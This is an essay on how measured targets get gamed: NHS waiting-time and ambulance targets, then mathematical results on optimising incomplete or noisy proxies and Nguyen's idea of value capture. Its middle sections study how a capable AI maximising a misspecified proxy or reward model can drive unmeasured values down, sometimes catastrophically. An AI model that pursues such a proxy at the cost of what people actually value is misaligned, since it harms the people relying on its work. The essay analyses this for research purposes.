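From 2001 the English National Health Service (NHS) gave its organisations, known as trusts, an annual star rating based on about 50 kinds of targets. The government published the ratings, and managers who missed important targets risked losing their jobs. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) calls this a system of "targets and terror" and compares it to Soviet planning.

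The reported results were impressive. In 2002, 23% of patients spent more than four hours in an emergency department, but by spring 2004 only 5.3% did. In March 2003, almost nobody on an English waiting list had waited more than a year for planned hospital treatment. The figures were 10% in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland, none of which had adopted star ratings.

Bevan and Hood then looked for signs that the figures were misleading. In 2004–05, hospitals reported that 96% of emergency patients had spent less than four hours in the department, but in a survey 77% of patients said they had. Patients can misjudge how long they waited, but many would have had to do so to explain a gap that large.

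Ambulance services were supposed to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Inspectors found evidence that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" their response times. In accurate records, the number of responses should fall fairly smoothly as the minutes pass, but some of these trusts had a spike at eight minutes, which suggests that staff had recorded slightly late arrivals as on time. Trusts also had some freedom over which calls to count as life-threatening. Across the country, the share of emergency calls classed this way ranged from under 10% to over 50%.

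Some of the tricks went beyond paperwork. Some hospitals left patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours, which could keep the ambulances from other emergencies. Another target was for emergency patients to be in a hospital bed within 12 hours of admission, so some staff put trolleys in hallways and called them beds.

In the worst case that Bevan and Hood describe, a major hospital met its waiting-time target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which did not count towards the target. Over two years, 25 patients lost their sight as a result, and the true number was probably higher. The waiting-time figures were accurate, but they did not measure the follow-up care that the hospital sacrificed to improve them.

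It is hard to say how common such behaviour was. Bevan and Hood cite studies that found gaming in between 7% and 33% of the organisations examined. The lower figure comes from spot checks of 41 trusts, where auditors found that three had deliberately misreported their waiting lists. But trusts supplied much of the data the government used to judge them, and nobody audited it systematically. Gaming came to light largely by chance, through individual inquiries and anecdotes. Bevan and Hood therefore conclude that the extent of the real improvement is unknown.

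### Evidence that the targets worked

Several economists have tried to measure the real improvement by comparing England with its neighbours. Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008), in *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care*, used Scotland, which had shared England's health policy until 1999 and then chose not to adopt the new regime. England set a maximum wait for planned treatment of 18 months and lowered it in steps to six, while Scotland's limit stayed at 12 months until 2003. If the two countries would otherwise have followed the same path, the effect of the targets is

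(England after − England before) − (Scotland after − Scotland before).

By this measure, the targets cut the average wait by 13 days and the 90th-percentile wait, which only one patient in ten exceeded, by 55 days. Much of the gap opened because waits in Scotland grew longer, so the result depends on whether English waits would also have grown without the targets. Propper and colleagues point to similar trends in Wales and Northern Ireland as a reason to think so. *Naming & Shaming* (Besley, Bevan and Burchardi, 2009) compared England with Wales, where failing hospitals faced different consequences. According to Propper and colleagues, an earlier version of that research also found that the targets had reduced waits.

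Propper and colleagues then checked for the harms that critics had predicted. Additions to the waiting lists rose by 8% relative to Scotland and planned admissions rose by 11%, which suggests that hospitals did not shorten their lists by accepting fewer patients. Neither emergency admissions nor the length of hospital stays changed detectably, so there was no sign that hospitals neglected emergencies or sent people home too soon. Deaths within 30 days of admission fell relative to Scotland, both among all patients and among those admitted with heart attacks. The targets may not have caused that fall, since death rates were no lower in the English hospitals under the most pressure to meet them. Death rates were no higher in those hospitals either, so there was no sign that the pressure led to more deaths.

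The study did find some manipulation. Hospitals could suspend patients from the waiting list, supposedly because they were not ready for treatment, or remove them altogether. Propper and colleagues measured the pressure on a hospital by the share of its waiting patients who would breach the target unless treated within three months. When that share rose by one percentage point, suspensions rose by about 2% and removals by about 2.7%, while admissions rose by just under 1%. Some of this may have been legitimate, such as removing people who no longer needed an operation. But the study's measures of patient care would have missed anyone who was wrongly removed and then never treated.

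Evaluations of the four-hour emergency target have been even more favourable. Kelman and Friedman (2009), in *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, examined all 155 English hospital trusts between 2003 and 2006. They looked for gaming and what they call effort substitution, in which staff neglect whatever nobody measures. Waits fell dramatically, and they found no evidence of either problem. Becker's Hospital Review describes a study of 15 emergency departments over the same years, in which deaths in the department and return visits within a week did not change. Return visits that ended in a hospital admission rose at first, then fell back.

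In *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2018) had data only from after the target began, so they could not compare the years before and after. Instead, they used a spike that the target had caused in records from 2011 to 2013, when a very large number of patients left the emergency department right at the four-hour mark. They estimated what the distribution of waits would have looked like without that spike, and compared patients' outcomes with those expected without the target.

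Gruber and colleagues estimate that the target shortened affected patients' waits by 19 minutes. It also led doctors to order more tests and admit more people to hospital, often apparently just to meet the deadline. Yet deaths within 30 days were 14% lower among the affected patients. Deaths fell by different amounts in groups whose waits had shortened by different amounts, but not in groups whose chances of admission had changed by different amounts. This suggests that the quicker treatment was saving lives and the extra admissions were not. The estimate assumes that staff did not select healthier patients to rush through before the deadline. The researchers found no such selection in the characteristics they could observe, but doctors can see signs of a patient's health that the data don't include.

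The spike at the threshold seems to have come partly from doctors treating people sooner, so an odd-looking distribution is not enough to show that patients were worse off. Such a spike can look like gaming, and Bevan and Hood list a similar peak at four hours among gaming responses.

*You Don't Always Get What You Want*, from the health economics research organisation OHE, however, summarises a study by Graham Cookson which found that waiting-time targets reduced waits at the expense of other measures of quality, including how often patients had to return to hospital. The studies that found no harm also relied on proxies for harm. Death rates are a reasonable check on emergency care, but they would have missed the 25 people who went blind.

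### Why some targets do more harm than others

High stakes produce real effort as well as gaming. Kentucky's state scores rose while its scores on the federal test, which had no stakes, stayed flat, and Chicago's teachers cheated more when incentives were stronger. The evidence of real effort comes from ambulance services, which had had an eight-minute target since 1996. In 1999–2000, some English services met it for only 40% of the relevant calls. After it became a key part of their star ratings, even the worst reached nearly 70%. Bevan and Hamblin (2009), in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*, note that the other UK countries had the same target but did not build it into a ranking. The pressure that led some English services to alter their records probably also led others to send ambulances faster.

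Whether people game a number depends a lot on how hard it is to improve honestly. English hospitals knew years in advance that the limits would tighten, and they received extra money to help meet them. Propper and colleagues think that both helped, and that staff may also have worked harder because almost everyone agreed that waits were too long. A teacher who has to raise reading scores by spring, with the same class and the same resources, has fewer honest options, and drilling pupils on likely questions may be the only method that works in time.

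The share of the goal that the measure covers matters at least as much. Patients dislike waiting, and for some a delay is dangerous, so a hospital that really shortens its waits has achieved part of what people want from it. A reading test, by contrast, samples a few dozen questions from a large subject, and nobody cares about those questions for their own sake. A target can also cover one part of a goal and omit another. At the eye clinic, new patients' waiting time mattered, but so did the care of existing patients, and the hospital could shorten new patients' waits by taking staff time from existing patients.

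Campbell takes another example, employment offices, from the sociologist Peter Blau. When managers judged staff by the number of cases they handled, staff rushed through interviews and made poor placements. When managers instead counted the people placed in jobs, staff concentrated on those easiest to place and neglected the ones who most needed help. The number of placements is closer to an employment office's purpose, but it still doesn't account for who gets the jobs.

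Independent checks can catch at least some of this. In Texarkana an outside evaluator discovered that the contractors were teaching the test, and Campbell wanted governments to build such watchdogs into their programmes. Patient surveys provided a similar check for English emergency departments, as the federal test did for Kentucky. These checks were useful partly because nobody was rewarded for doing well on them. If Kentucky had started paying schools by their federal scores, teachers would have had a reason to prepare pupils for that test as well.

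Bevan and Hood make the same point with the case of Harold Shipman, an English family doctor who murdered at least 215 of his patients between 1975 and 1998. Statisticians later showed that a system for monitoring deaths, applied to old records, would have identified him in 1988. But Shipman seems to have been able to stop killing when he thought he was under suspicion. Bevan and Hood argue that he would probably have stayed below the system's threshold if he had known it. They recommend making checks less predictable and sending inspectors in person.

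### How strong the law is

Campbell was more cautious than many people who quote him. He offered his laws "at least for the U.S. scene" and called his evidence "predominantly anecdotal". He claimed only that heavier use of an indicator makes corruption more likely.

Later evidence gives good support to Campbell's claim that the number itself gets corrupted. When jobs or money depend on a figure, some people will usually manipulate it, and Propper and colleagues found signs of this even in a policy they judged a success. Anyone who uses such a figure to make decisions or train an AI system should expect it to be less accurate than it was before jobs or money depended on it.

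The claim that the work gets worse is less certain. It did at the eye clinic and probably in the burglary cases Skolnick described, but the four-hour target seems to have saved lives while distorting doctors' decisions. I would not treat either English result as typical, because scandals attract inquiries and large statistical studies can only find harms that somebody recorded.

This matters most for activities that leave few records. Waiting times are easy to log, patients care about them directly, and outsiders can use death registers and surveys to check what else has changed. Help at the library has none of these advantages. If the council paid librarians by the loan, the librarians might well spend less time with confused visitors, and no register would show that those visitors had stopped coming.

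## When pursuing a proxy lowers true value: the mathematical results

A scheduler that maximises the loan count can take every hour away from confused visitors, even if nobody games the count. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists have worked out mathematically when this happens and when it leaves people worse off.

### Why unmeasured features fall to their minimum

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, describe a state of the world as a list of *n* numbers, one for each feature that people care about. In Neth's restatement, their model has four parts:

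- True value, *V*, depends on all *n* features and rises with each of them.
- The proxy, *P*, depends on only some of the features and rises with each of those.
- A cost function, *c*, also rises with every feature, and a state is possible only if its cost is no more than zero. This represents limited resources.
- Each feature has a lower bound, the least of it that there can be.

All three functions are continuous, so small changes in the features change the functions' values only slightly. An optimiser then moves from one possible state to another until *P* is as high as it can be. The model includes no assumptions about the optimiser's route.

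In the library, let *m* be the hours spent on lending, which the council measures through loans, and *u* the hours spent on help, which it doesn't measure. Neither can be negative, and their sum can't exceed 100. More hours of lending produce more loans, so maximising loans means maximising *m*.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimiser settles on a final state, every unmeasured feature is at its lower bound there. The proof takes four steps:

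1. Suppose the proxy is as high as possible, but some unmeasured feature is still above its minimum.
2. Reduce that feature slightly. The proxy stays the same, because it doesn't depend on that feature.
3. The reduction frees some resources, because every feature uses some. Spend them on a small increase in a measured feature.
4. The proxy has now gone up, so it wasn't as high as possible in step 1. That is a contradiction.

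The proof doesn't depend on how much anyone cares about the unmeasured feature. Even if the council thought an hour of help was worth a thousand hours of lending, a scheduler that maximised loans would still cut help to zero.

But step 3 can fail. A librarian's politeness takes no time, so being ruder would free no hours for the desk. The proof also fails if help produces some loans. Suppose the library lends 120√*m* + 20√*u* books. A scheduler that maximised this total would leave about three of the 100 hours for help rather than none, but the council might have wanted fifty.

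Neth points out that the theorem also covers some correlated proxies, where people care about *x* but the optimiser maximises *y*. If *x* and *y* use the same resources, the optimiser will drive *x* to its minimum. This is one explanation of why correlations disappear when someone acts on them.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a website that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Attention is limited, so the squares of the four quantities can add up to at most 100. The highest possible total is 20, with 5 of each. If the designers maximise only revenue plus engagement, and nothing stops the other two from falling to zero, the total ends at about 14.1. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that the site ended up worse than it started whichever two quantities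 they put in the proxy.

### When the minimum is bad

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that reducing something to its minimum "may not even be suboptimal". If people would happily give up all the help for more loans, the scheduler is doing what they want. To prove that optimisation does harm, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore need a further condition, which they call compactness.

Compactness requires that, for any level of value *x*, the set of states that are achievable with the available resources and worth at least *x* is closed and bounded. Roughly, nobody can keep changing the world in one direction without running out of resources or pushing value below *x*. Given compactness, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that maximising any incomplete proxy will eventually push true value below any given level, provided an unmeasured feature can fall low enough.

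Neth thinks that this proviso makes compactness too weak. In his example, true value is *x* + *y*, the proxy is *x*, neither *x* nor *y* can fall below zero, and resources require that 2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20. These constraints satisfy compactness. Maximising the proxy brings true value to about 4.25, which is a loss if the optimiser starts from *x* = *y* = 3, where true value is 6, but a gain if it starts from *x* = *y* = 2, where true value is 4. True value would end up lower if *y* could go far below zero, but the example rules that out. A library can't spend a negative number of hours helping visitors either, so a theorem about what would happen if it could is of little use to its council.

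Compactness is also too strong a condition, because it excludes every measure of value that has a worst possible level. If there is such a level, every feasible state is worth at least that much, including states with less and less of every feature. The condition ignores the features' lower bounds, so this set of states is unbounded and therefore not compact. Yet proxies can do damage even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. Suppose we rescale *x* + *y* in Neth's example to lie between 0 and 1, without changing the order of the states. The optimiser ends in the same state, and people rank that state exactly as they did before, but compactness no longer holds.

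Neth proposes two replacements. One, Minimal Balance, holds if every state with the highest possible true value has at least one unmeasured feature above its minimum. In the library example, this means the best possible library spends some time on help. Maximising the proxy cuts that time to zero, and so misses the best outcome.

Actual Balance holds if some unmeasured feature is above its minimum now, and every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. Maximising the proxy must then leave people worse off than they were at the start.

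To accept Actual Balance, the council only has to believe that today's library is better than any library that offers no help, however many books that library lends. It doesn't have to put a number on anything. Neth finds the condition plausible because he thinks that the world is already somewhat well-rounded and that there is usually some reason for the way things are. That seems reasonable for a library whose staff have adjusted its routines over decades. It is less convincing where the measured feature is in a terrible state, as English waiting times were in 2001, because there is then much more to gain from improving it.

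### The library, worked through

Suppose the library's true value is √*m* + √*u*, so that each extra hour of an activity adds less than the hour before. If the library starts with 70 hours of lending and 30 of help, its value is √70 + √30 = 13.84. A scheduler that maximises loans moves all 100 hours to lending, and value falls to √100 = 10. The best division, 50 hours each, would give 14.14. Both of Neth's conditions hold, since the best division includes help and any division without help would be worse than the starting one.

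Now suppose lending matters three times as much, so that value is 3√*m* + √*u*, and the library starts with 50 hours of each, for a value of 28.28. Maximising loans moves all 100 hours to lending and raises the value to 30, although the best split, 90 hours of lending and ten of help, would give 31.62. Minimal Balance holds because the best split includes some help. Actual Balance fails because a library with no help would be better than the present one.

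Neth defines two kinds of proxy loss. Ideal proxy loss is the highest possible true value minus the true value reached by maximising the proxy. Actual proxy loss is the true value at the start minus the true value reached by maximising the proxy.

| | √*m* + √*u*, from 70/30 | 3√*m* + √*u*, from 50/50 |
|---|---|---|
| Value at the start | 13.84 | 28.28 |
| Highest possible value | 14.14 | 31.62 |
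| Value when loans are highest | 10 | 30 |
| Ideal proxy loss | 4.14 | 1.62 |
| Actual proxy loss | 3.84 | −1.72 (a gain) |
| Minimal Balance | holds | holds |
| Actual Balance | holds | fails |

Ideal proxy loss is the most value the council should give up to find out what it really values and pursue that instead. Where lending matters three times as much, an inquiry that used up the equivalent of two units of value would not be worthwhile. Actual proxy loss shows whether the council should use the proxy when the only alternative is to leave things alone. A council that rejected the loan count on principle would miss a gain of 1.72.

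Whether maximising loans does good or harm depends on weights that the council doesn't know. From a 50/50 start, it does harm if lending matters less than about 2.4 times as much as help, and good if it matters more. A council that knew only that lending matters two or three times as much as help couldn't tell whether to switch the scheduler on.

### When the proxy is the goal plus an error

A proxy can also include everything that matters but measure it inaccurately. Suppose the city has a simulator that scores thousands of possible rotas, and each score is the rota's true value plus an error. The city keeps only the highest-scoring rotas. As it becomes more selective, the true value of the rotas it keeps may go on rising, level off or fall.

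Which of these happens depends largely on the tails of the distributions, meaning how quickly very large values become rare. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, analyze several cases, most with errors independent of true value.

If value and error both follow normal distributions, selecting for a higher score stays useful. In the librarians' case, a rota with higher visitor ratings is still better on average.

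If true value has an upper limit and errors follow an exponential distribution, the average true value of the chosen rotas rises at first as selection becomes stricter, then levels off, after which higher scores reflect only larger errors.

Stricter selection can do harm if true value has an upper limit and errors follow a power law, in which a few errors are enormous. As the city raises the bar, the average true value of the chosen rotas rises, then falls back towards the average for all rotas. Suppose that errors above any high threshold average 1.5 times that threshold, and that the city keeps rotas scoring at least 10. A rota with a true value of 1 needs an error of at least 9 to pass. Such errors average 13.5, so the rotas of this kind that pass score 14.5 on average. A worthless rota needs an error of at least 10. Such errors average 15, so the worthless rotas that pass score 15 on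 average. Worthless rotas pass less often, but those that pass tend to have higher scores, so raising the bar further increases their share of the chosen rotas.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves more general versions of the good and bad cases. If errors have a heavy tail and true value has a sufficiently lighter one, then as we select for ever higher scores, average true value approaches that of a random choice. If errors have a light enough tail and true value has no upper limit, average true value rises without limit.

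As long as errors are independent of value, selection can't do worse than choosing at random. A better rota needs a smaller error in its favor to reach any given score, so it is at least as likely to pass as a worse one. Strict selection is "harmful" here only in the sense that it does worse than moderate selection.

The city can't tell how selective to be just from a strong correlation between score and value. For heavy-tailed errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest as a rough rule that selection can backfire once the city keeps a smaller share of the options than √(1/*ρ*² − 1), where *ρ* is the correlation across all the options. By this rule, the city should keep at least the top 49% if the correlation is 0.9, and at least the top 14% if it is 0.99. To choose the top 1% safely, it would need a correlation of 0.99995. But if value and errors are both normal, another of their approximations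 implies that a score with a correlation of 0.99 stays informative until the city is choosing roughly one rota in 50 billion, and even then further selection does no harm.

### When errors depend on value

Kwa and colleagues think the independence assumption, though convenient, fails in practice. They give an example in which even normally distributed errors cause trouble. To apply it to rotas, suppose true values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The simulator scores very good and very bad rotas perfectly, but its scores for middling rotas (between −1 and 1) contain large random errors. These errors average zero, so the simulator isn't biased for or against any rota. Yet almost every extremely high score will belong to a middling rota with a large positive error, because exceptional rotas are much rarer than such errors. Stricter selection will therefore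 never get the city much beyond a value of 1.

Results can be far worse if extreme errors are more likely among bad options. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the proxy's error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of true value, but has a thicker tail where true value is lower. As selection by the proxy becomes stricter, the average true value of the chosen options falls without limit. They built the case to show how bad the results can get, and don't suggest that it is typical.

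Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, examine dependence between value and error more systematically. If the two are jointly normal and value varies more than error, selection keeps raising value whatever their correlation. In their other example, errors have heavy tails and tend to be larger for worse options, and selection drives value down to its minimum. Value falls faster when the errors' tail is lighter, because a very large error is then stronger evidence of a bad option. So the thickness of the tail may not be enough to predict how a proxy will behave.

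El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a system that recommends content to a user whose tastes shift towards whatever they have already seen. They scored 100,000 versions of the system with a measure that was right about the user's original tastes but underestimated how addictive the content was. The measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the true goal, but the version that did best on the measure scored only 986 on the true goal, while the best available version scored 56,539. The simulation represents the user with a couple of equations, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't treat the result as strong evidence about real systems. It does show that choosing the version that scores highest on a measure can lead to a very bad result, even when the measure seems to correlate well with the true goal.

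### How much a designer would have to specify

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) examines how much information about people's preferences a proxy must contain before a very capable AI can safely maximise it. The paper considers objectives that score outcomes, regardless of the actions that led to them. The designer fixes the objective before the AI learns what is possible in its environment.

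Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparing two AIs. The first knows nothing about its surroundings or about what people want, so it is useless but mostly harmless. A robot with random settings, for instance, will probably fall over and stay there. The second understands its surroundings perfectly but pursues a random goal, and it is much more dangerous because it can rearrange the world to suit that goal. They call an outcome catastrophic if its value falls below some threshold between the values these two AIs would produce.

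Let *t* be that threshold, and let *b* be the value of pursuing the best random goal, plus half a standard deviation. Let *a* be the average chance that a capable AI could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, taking whichever outcome is easiest. To avoid catastrophe, the proxy must contain at least

(1/*a*) × [*t* log₂(*t*/*b*) + (1 − *t*) log₂((1 − *t*)/(1 − *b*))]

bits of information about the true reward. The part in square brackets reflects how hard it is to pick out an acceptable outcome. The factor 1/*a* is there because that outcome may turn out to be impossible. The designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes the AI will be able to reach, so the objective has to be right about a great many alternatives.

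For example, if *t* is 0.5 and *b* is 0.01, the part in brackets comes to about 2.3 bits. If *a* is one in a billion, the proxy needs at least 2.3 billion bits. A person who chooses between two options conveys at most one bit, so the designer would have to collect at least 2.3 billion such choices. Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be much larger. They suggest it might take terabytes to specify one outcome, and that the designer might need to specify millions or billions of outcomes. But these figures are guesses, and the result is very sensitive to them. If *a* were one in a thousand, the minimum would be about 2,300 choices, though meeting the minimum wouldn't guarantee safety.

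The theorem also relies on strong assumptions. It treats the reward for each outcome as a separate random draw, so learning that one outcome is terrible gives no information about another that is almost identical. But people value similar outcomes similarly. For example, a blackout that starts at 3:01 is about as bad as one that starts at 3:00.

Marklund and colleagues therefore extend the theorem to groups of outcomes that share the same reward. They argue that the requirement would still be huge, because similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together. Their argument is doubtful for broad groups. A capable AI may be unable to produce one exact sequence of events on an electricity grid, but it could probably find some way to keep the power on. If all the outcomes in such a broad group had the same reward, *a* would be close to one and the minimum would shrink to a few bits.

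The theorem also assumes that what people value is independent of what the AI can bring about. This is questionable too, because people formed their preferences in the world the AI would act on.

Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. They consider an AI that maximises

*λ* × (expected proxy reward) − (distance from a harmless starting behaviour).

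The number *λ* represents optimisation pressure. When *λ* is small, the AI stays close to the harmless behaviour, and as it grows, the AI pursues the proxy more strongly. As long as some of the harmless options might be better than others, some combination of proxy and *λ* does better than the harmless behaviour alone, however little information the designer can supply. A proxy can therefore be useful to a more limited AI even if it would be catastrophic for a very capable AI to pursue it.

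A designer can't use the law to find the right amount of pressure, and the law doesn't apply to every proxy. In the library worth √*m* + √*u* that starts at 70/30, moving just one hour to the desk lowers value from 13.84 to 13.81, so the loan count would not be a useful target there, however weakly it was pursued.

### Why a fixed wage can beat a bonus

Economists had already reached a similar conclusion about people. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, study an employer who wants an employee to do several tasks but can't measure them all equally well. In most of their analysis, how burdensome the employee finds her work depends only on the total attention she gives it, so paying more for one task draws attention away from the others. They prove that the best contract can be a fixed wage, even when one task is easy to measure and the employee would respond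 strongly to a bonus. More generally, the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the incentives should be for tasks that compete with it.

In their model, the best contract maximises the benefit of the work minus the costs of the employee's effort and of the risk she bears because her pay depends on imperfect measurements. A bonus has to increase the benefit by enough to cover the costs it adds. If it pulls her attention away from something valuable, it may not increase the benefit at all.

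Suppose a librarian works 100 hours for a fixed wage, doesn't mind which task she does, and divides her time as her manager asks. If value is √*m* + √*u*, where *m* is her hours at the loan desk and *u* is her hours on the other task, an even split produces 14.14. Any bonus for loans, however small, gives her a reason to spend all her time at the desk. It may also persuade her to work longer, but she would need 200 hours at the desk to produce 14.14. If lending matters three times as much, a bonus does far less damage, because she would need only about 111 hours to match the best result under a fixed wage.

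Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend giving the tasks that are easy to measure to one worker, with strong incentives, and the rest to another, with weaker ones. The library could pay one person by the loan and another a fixed wage to help visitors. Neither would then have to divide their attention between the two kinds of task. But someone still has to decide how many hours to give each worker, and a scheduler that maximised loans would give all the hours to the worker who handles loans.

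The theory fits some familiar patterns. Freelance writers are often paid by the word, while staff reporters on the same publication receive a salary. Franchise owners have strong financial incentives, but managers of identical company-owned shops may have none. Measurement problems may not be the cause of these pay differences, since freelancers and franchise owners differ from employees in other ways.

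The advice to use weak incentives doesn't transfer directly to AI. A small bonus may leave room for a librarian's other motives, such as professional pride or sympathy for a confused pensioner. But a scheduler that maximises one-tenth of the loan count will choose exactly the same rota as one that maximises the whole count. To weaken the scheduler's incentive, the designer has to add something to its objective that is traded off against the proxy, such as the penalty in Goldilocks' Law for moving away from harmless behaviour.

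### How soon failure comes

None of these results predicts when a proxy will start to do harm. Neth's argument concerns the state an optimiser reaches in the long run, and he notes that nothing follows about its speed without further assumptions about how it gets there. In the library where lending matters three times as much, the theorem applies equally to a slow scheduler and a fast one. A scheduler that moved one hour a month to the desk would improve the library for 40 months, then undo about half of the improvement over the next ten. A scheduler that calculated the best rota for loans would assign all 100 hours to the desk on its first night.

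The tail results describe how selective someone can be, not how long they can go on. The safe degree of selectivity also varies enormously. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's examples, where both value and error have heavy tails, harm begins only when selection reaches about one option in four million. Predicting the turning point requires knowing how errors behave among the most extreme options, which are usually the ones people have observed least.

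Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, conclude that developers can't locate the breaking point in advance. They also think that harm under strong optimisation is plausibly the default, and therefore call for a limit on how far developers optimise general-purpose AI. Their point about prediction is strongest where nobody ever observes the true outcome. If researchers eventually observe outcomes, as in a drug trial, they can check whether higher scores still go with better results, at least over the range they have tried. The claim about the default goes further than the theorems, which show harm under some distributions and benefit under others but don't establish which distributions describe real AI systems. Kwa and colleagues found that the scores from two models trained to predict human ratings were consistent with light tails, though they suspect that the errors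 depend on true value.

The models also leave out events that would affect the timing. Visitors might complain, or a new manager might take over the scheduler's decisions before help reached zero. Neth accepts that such interference could prevent a failure, but thinks it unwise to rely on it. He suggests stopping the optimiser when things start getting worse, but somebody would have to notice the decline, and the library's loan count wouldn't reveal it because it would still be rising.

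## The case that measurement misses or changes what is valued

The theorems about proxy failure assume that people's values stay fixed while a system optimises a proxy, but critics of measurement doubt this. A council that reads the loan figures every month for ten years may come to believe that a good library is one that lends a lot of books, even if it never switches on a scheduler. Some philosophers add that certain things people care about have no common scale, so a single score misrepresents them however carefully someone designs it.

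### How a number takes over

In *Value Capture*, Nguyen (2024) describes a holiday a relative of his took with two friends who wore Fitbits, wristbands that count steps. The friends wouldn't go to the opera because it involved too little walking, and they cancelled dinners when they were short of their daily goal. Nguyen guesses that they put steps first because they had a clear number for steps and nothing similar for art or friendship, not because they had decided that steps mattered more.

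On his definition, value capture happens when three conditions hold:

1. A person or group has values that are rich, subtle or still forming.
2. Their surroundings, often an institution, present an explicit version of some value, which is usually simplified, standardised or numerical.
3. That version, unmodified, comes to dominate their reasoning in that part of life.

The third condition excludes many ordinary uses of numbers. Someone might count steps to get healthier, check after a few months whether she feels better, and stop if she doesn't. Nguyen exempts proxies like hers, which people choose, monitor and adapt in light of their fuller values. But consent is not enough for an exemption. Many people buy a Fitbit because they want its numbers to govern their decisions, and he counts them as captured if that happens.

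People can find it hard to notice their own capture. In what Nguyen calls application capture, they describe their values as before but use the number to judge whether they are living up to them. An academic may still say that he cares about truth but judge an article's success by its citation count. The council could keep promising in its mission statement to serve the whole city while discussing the library's performance only in terms of loans. This is a problem for anyone who relies on reflective control as a safeguard. It also weakens Neth's suggestion of stopping an optimiser in time, though Neth's theorem otherwise gives Nguyen some support from decision theory.

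Nguyen's main evidence comes from the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, who studied *US News and World Report*'s rankings of American law schools. Before the rankings, students often chose between schools with different missions, such as corporate law or service to a poor community, and had to think about what they wanted. Afterwards, most aimed for the highest-ranked school that would take them. Many schools also abandoned their missions, because they lost donations and applicants when they fell in the rankings.

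Nguyen says the schools may only have been responding to incentives, as Campbell's law would predict. He thinks most of the students had come to care about the rank itself, but that is harder to establish because employers look at rankings too. His other example is the United Nations' Human Development Index, which ranks countries by quality of life. The committee behind it published a long report warning that the ranking was a gross simplification. Governments largely ignored the report and became very keen to climb the ranking, though no money depended on it. But ministers might only have wanted good headlines. These studies make a strong case that value capture happens, but they don't show how common it is.

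### Why the number wins the argument

Part of Nguyen's explanation is psychological. People are more inclined to believe a statement when it is easy to take in, for example because it is familiar or in a legible font. Numbers are familiar to everyone, so he suggests a ranking may get more trust than its method deserves, and more than a student's vague sense that a school would suit her. The experiments he cites concern fonts and repetition, so applying them to rankings is conjecture. He also thinks clear goals are a relief, because ordinary values are hard to apply and often conflict, whereas someone with a step target always knows what to do next and how well she has done.

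Numbers have a further advantage when people must justify themselves to others. Nguyen takes this point from the historian Theodore Porter, who contrasts two measures of land. A hide was the amount that would support an average family, so it was smaller in a fertile valley than in a desert, while an acre is the same size everywhere. A king who gave each of his soldiers a hide would treat them more equally than one who gave each of them ten acres, but only local people could say how big a hide was. Distant officials could administer acres, so acres replaced hides as government became more centralised.

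The library has the same difficulty. A manager can tell the treasurer that loans rose by 4%, and the treasurer will understand without having visited. To explain why a librarian was right to spend an afternoon with one man, the manager would have to describe the man, his letter from the housing office and what he had already tried. A ten-minute budget meeting leaves little time for that, so the manager will probably talk about loans.

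Even when a group sets its own targets, the need to coordinate can filter out some of what its members care about. Nguyen calls this value swamping. He took part in a campaign to protect the humanities at his university. The campaign settled on two targets: 5% more academic posts and a 20% increase in the representation of people of colour. He would also have liked to push for creative work and a wider range of intellectual interests, but the campaign's representatives would change over the years, and they had no way to track such vague goals.

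### Why a better metric may not help

Nguyen argues that even a metric that serves an institution well is usually a bad thing for a person to adopt as a value, so finding better measures than the law school rankings or the loan count would not solve the whole problem.

Nguyen relies on an idea from the philosopher Elijah Millgram, who thinks people discover which goals suit them by living with them. When Nguyen took up rock climbing, he adopted the usual goal of climbing ever harder routes, and it made him miserable. He then looked for elegant climbs and tried to do them with as much control as he could, and he came home from climbing trips happy. He could tell from his dread that the first goal suited him badly, and he was able to change it. But an institution's metric has to mean the same thing everywhere so that people can compare and add up the results. Its users therefore can't adjust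 it to their own experience, just as a Fitbit's owner can't change what counts as a step.

Nguyen claims only that tailored values tend to make people's lives go better, and leaves open whether choosing one's own values is good in itself. His argument is therefore open to counterexamples. A heavy drinker may tailor his idea of health to accommodate his drinking, and a standard limit on units of alcohol would serve him better than his own experience does. Some purposes also require shared targets, and Nguyen gives carbon emissions and vaccination rates as examples. He therefore recommends "value federalism", in which people set some values for whole societies, some for communities and some for themselves, much as countries divide lawmaking between national and local government.

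The argument also depends on the methods large organisations now use to handle information, which Nguyen says inevitably lose context. Those methods are changing. A language model can read ten thousand pages of librarians' notes, so a city could keep much more of the context. But a scheduler that divides hours among twelve branches would still need to turn the notes into something it could compare across branches.

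### Why scores do less harm in games

Game scores are as crude as any institutional metric, yet people love them. Nguyen's popular book *The Score* (2026) tries to explain why people respond to the two so differently. In *Scoring systems, games, and value capture*, a Tanner Humanities Center podcast about the book, he gives the answer, which he admits will sound "really dumb," that you can stop playing a game. Players can also switch to another game or change the rules, whereas a student can't opt out of having her grades averaged.

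He also distinguishes a goal from a purpose. When friends play cards, each one's goal is to win, but their purpose is to have fun. They can try as hard as they like to win and still ask afterward whether they enjoyed the evening. A captured person still pursues the goal but has lost the purpose.

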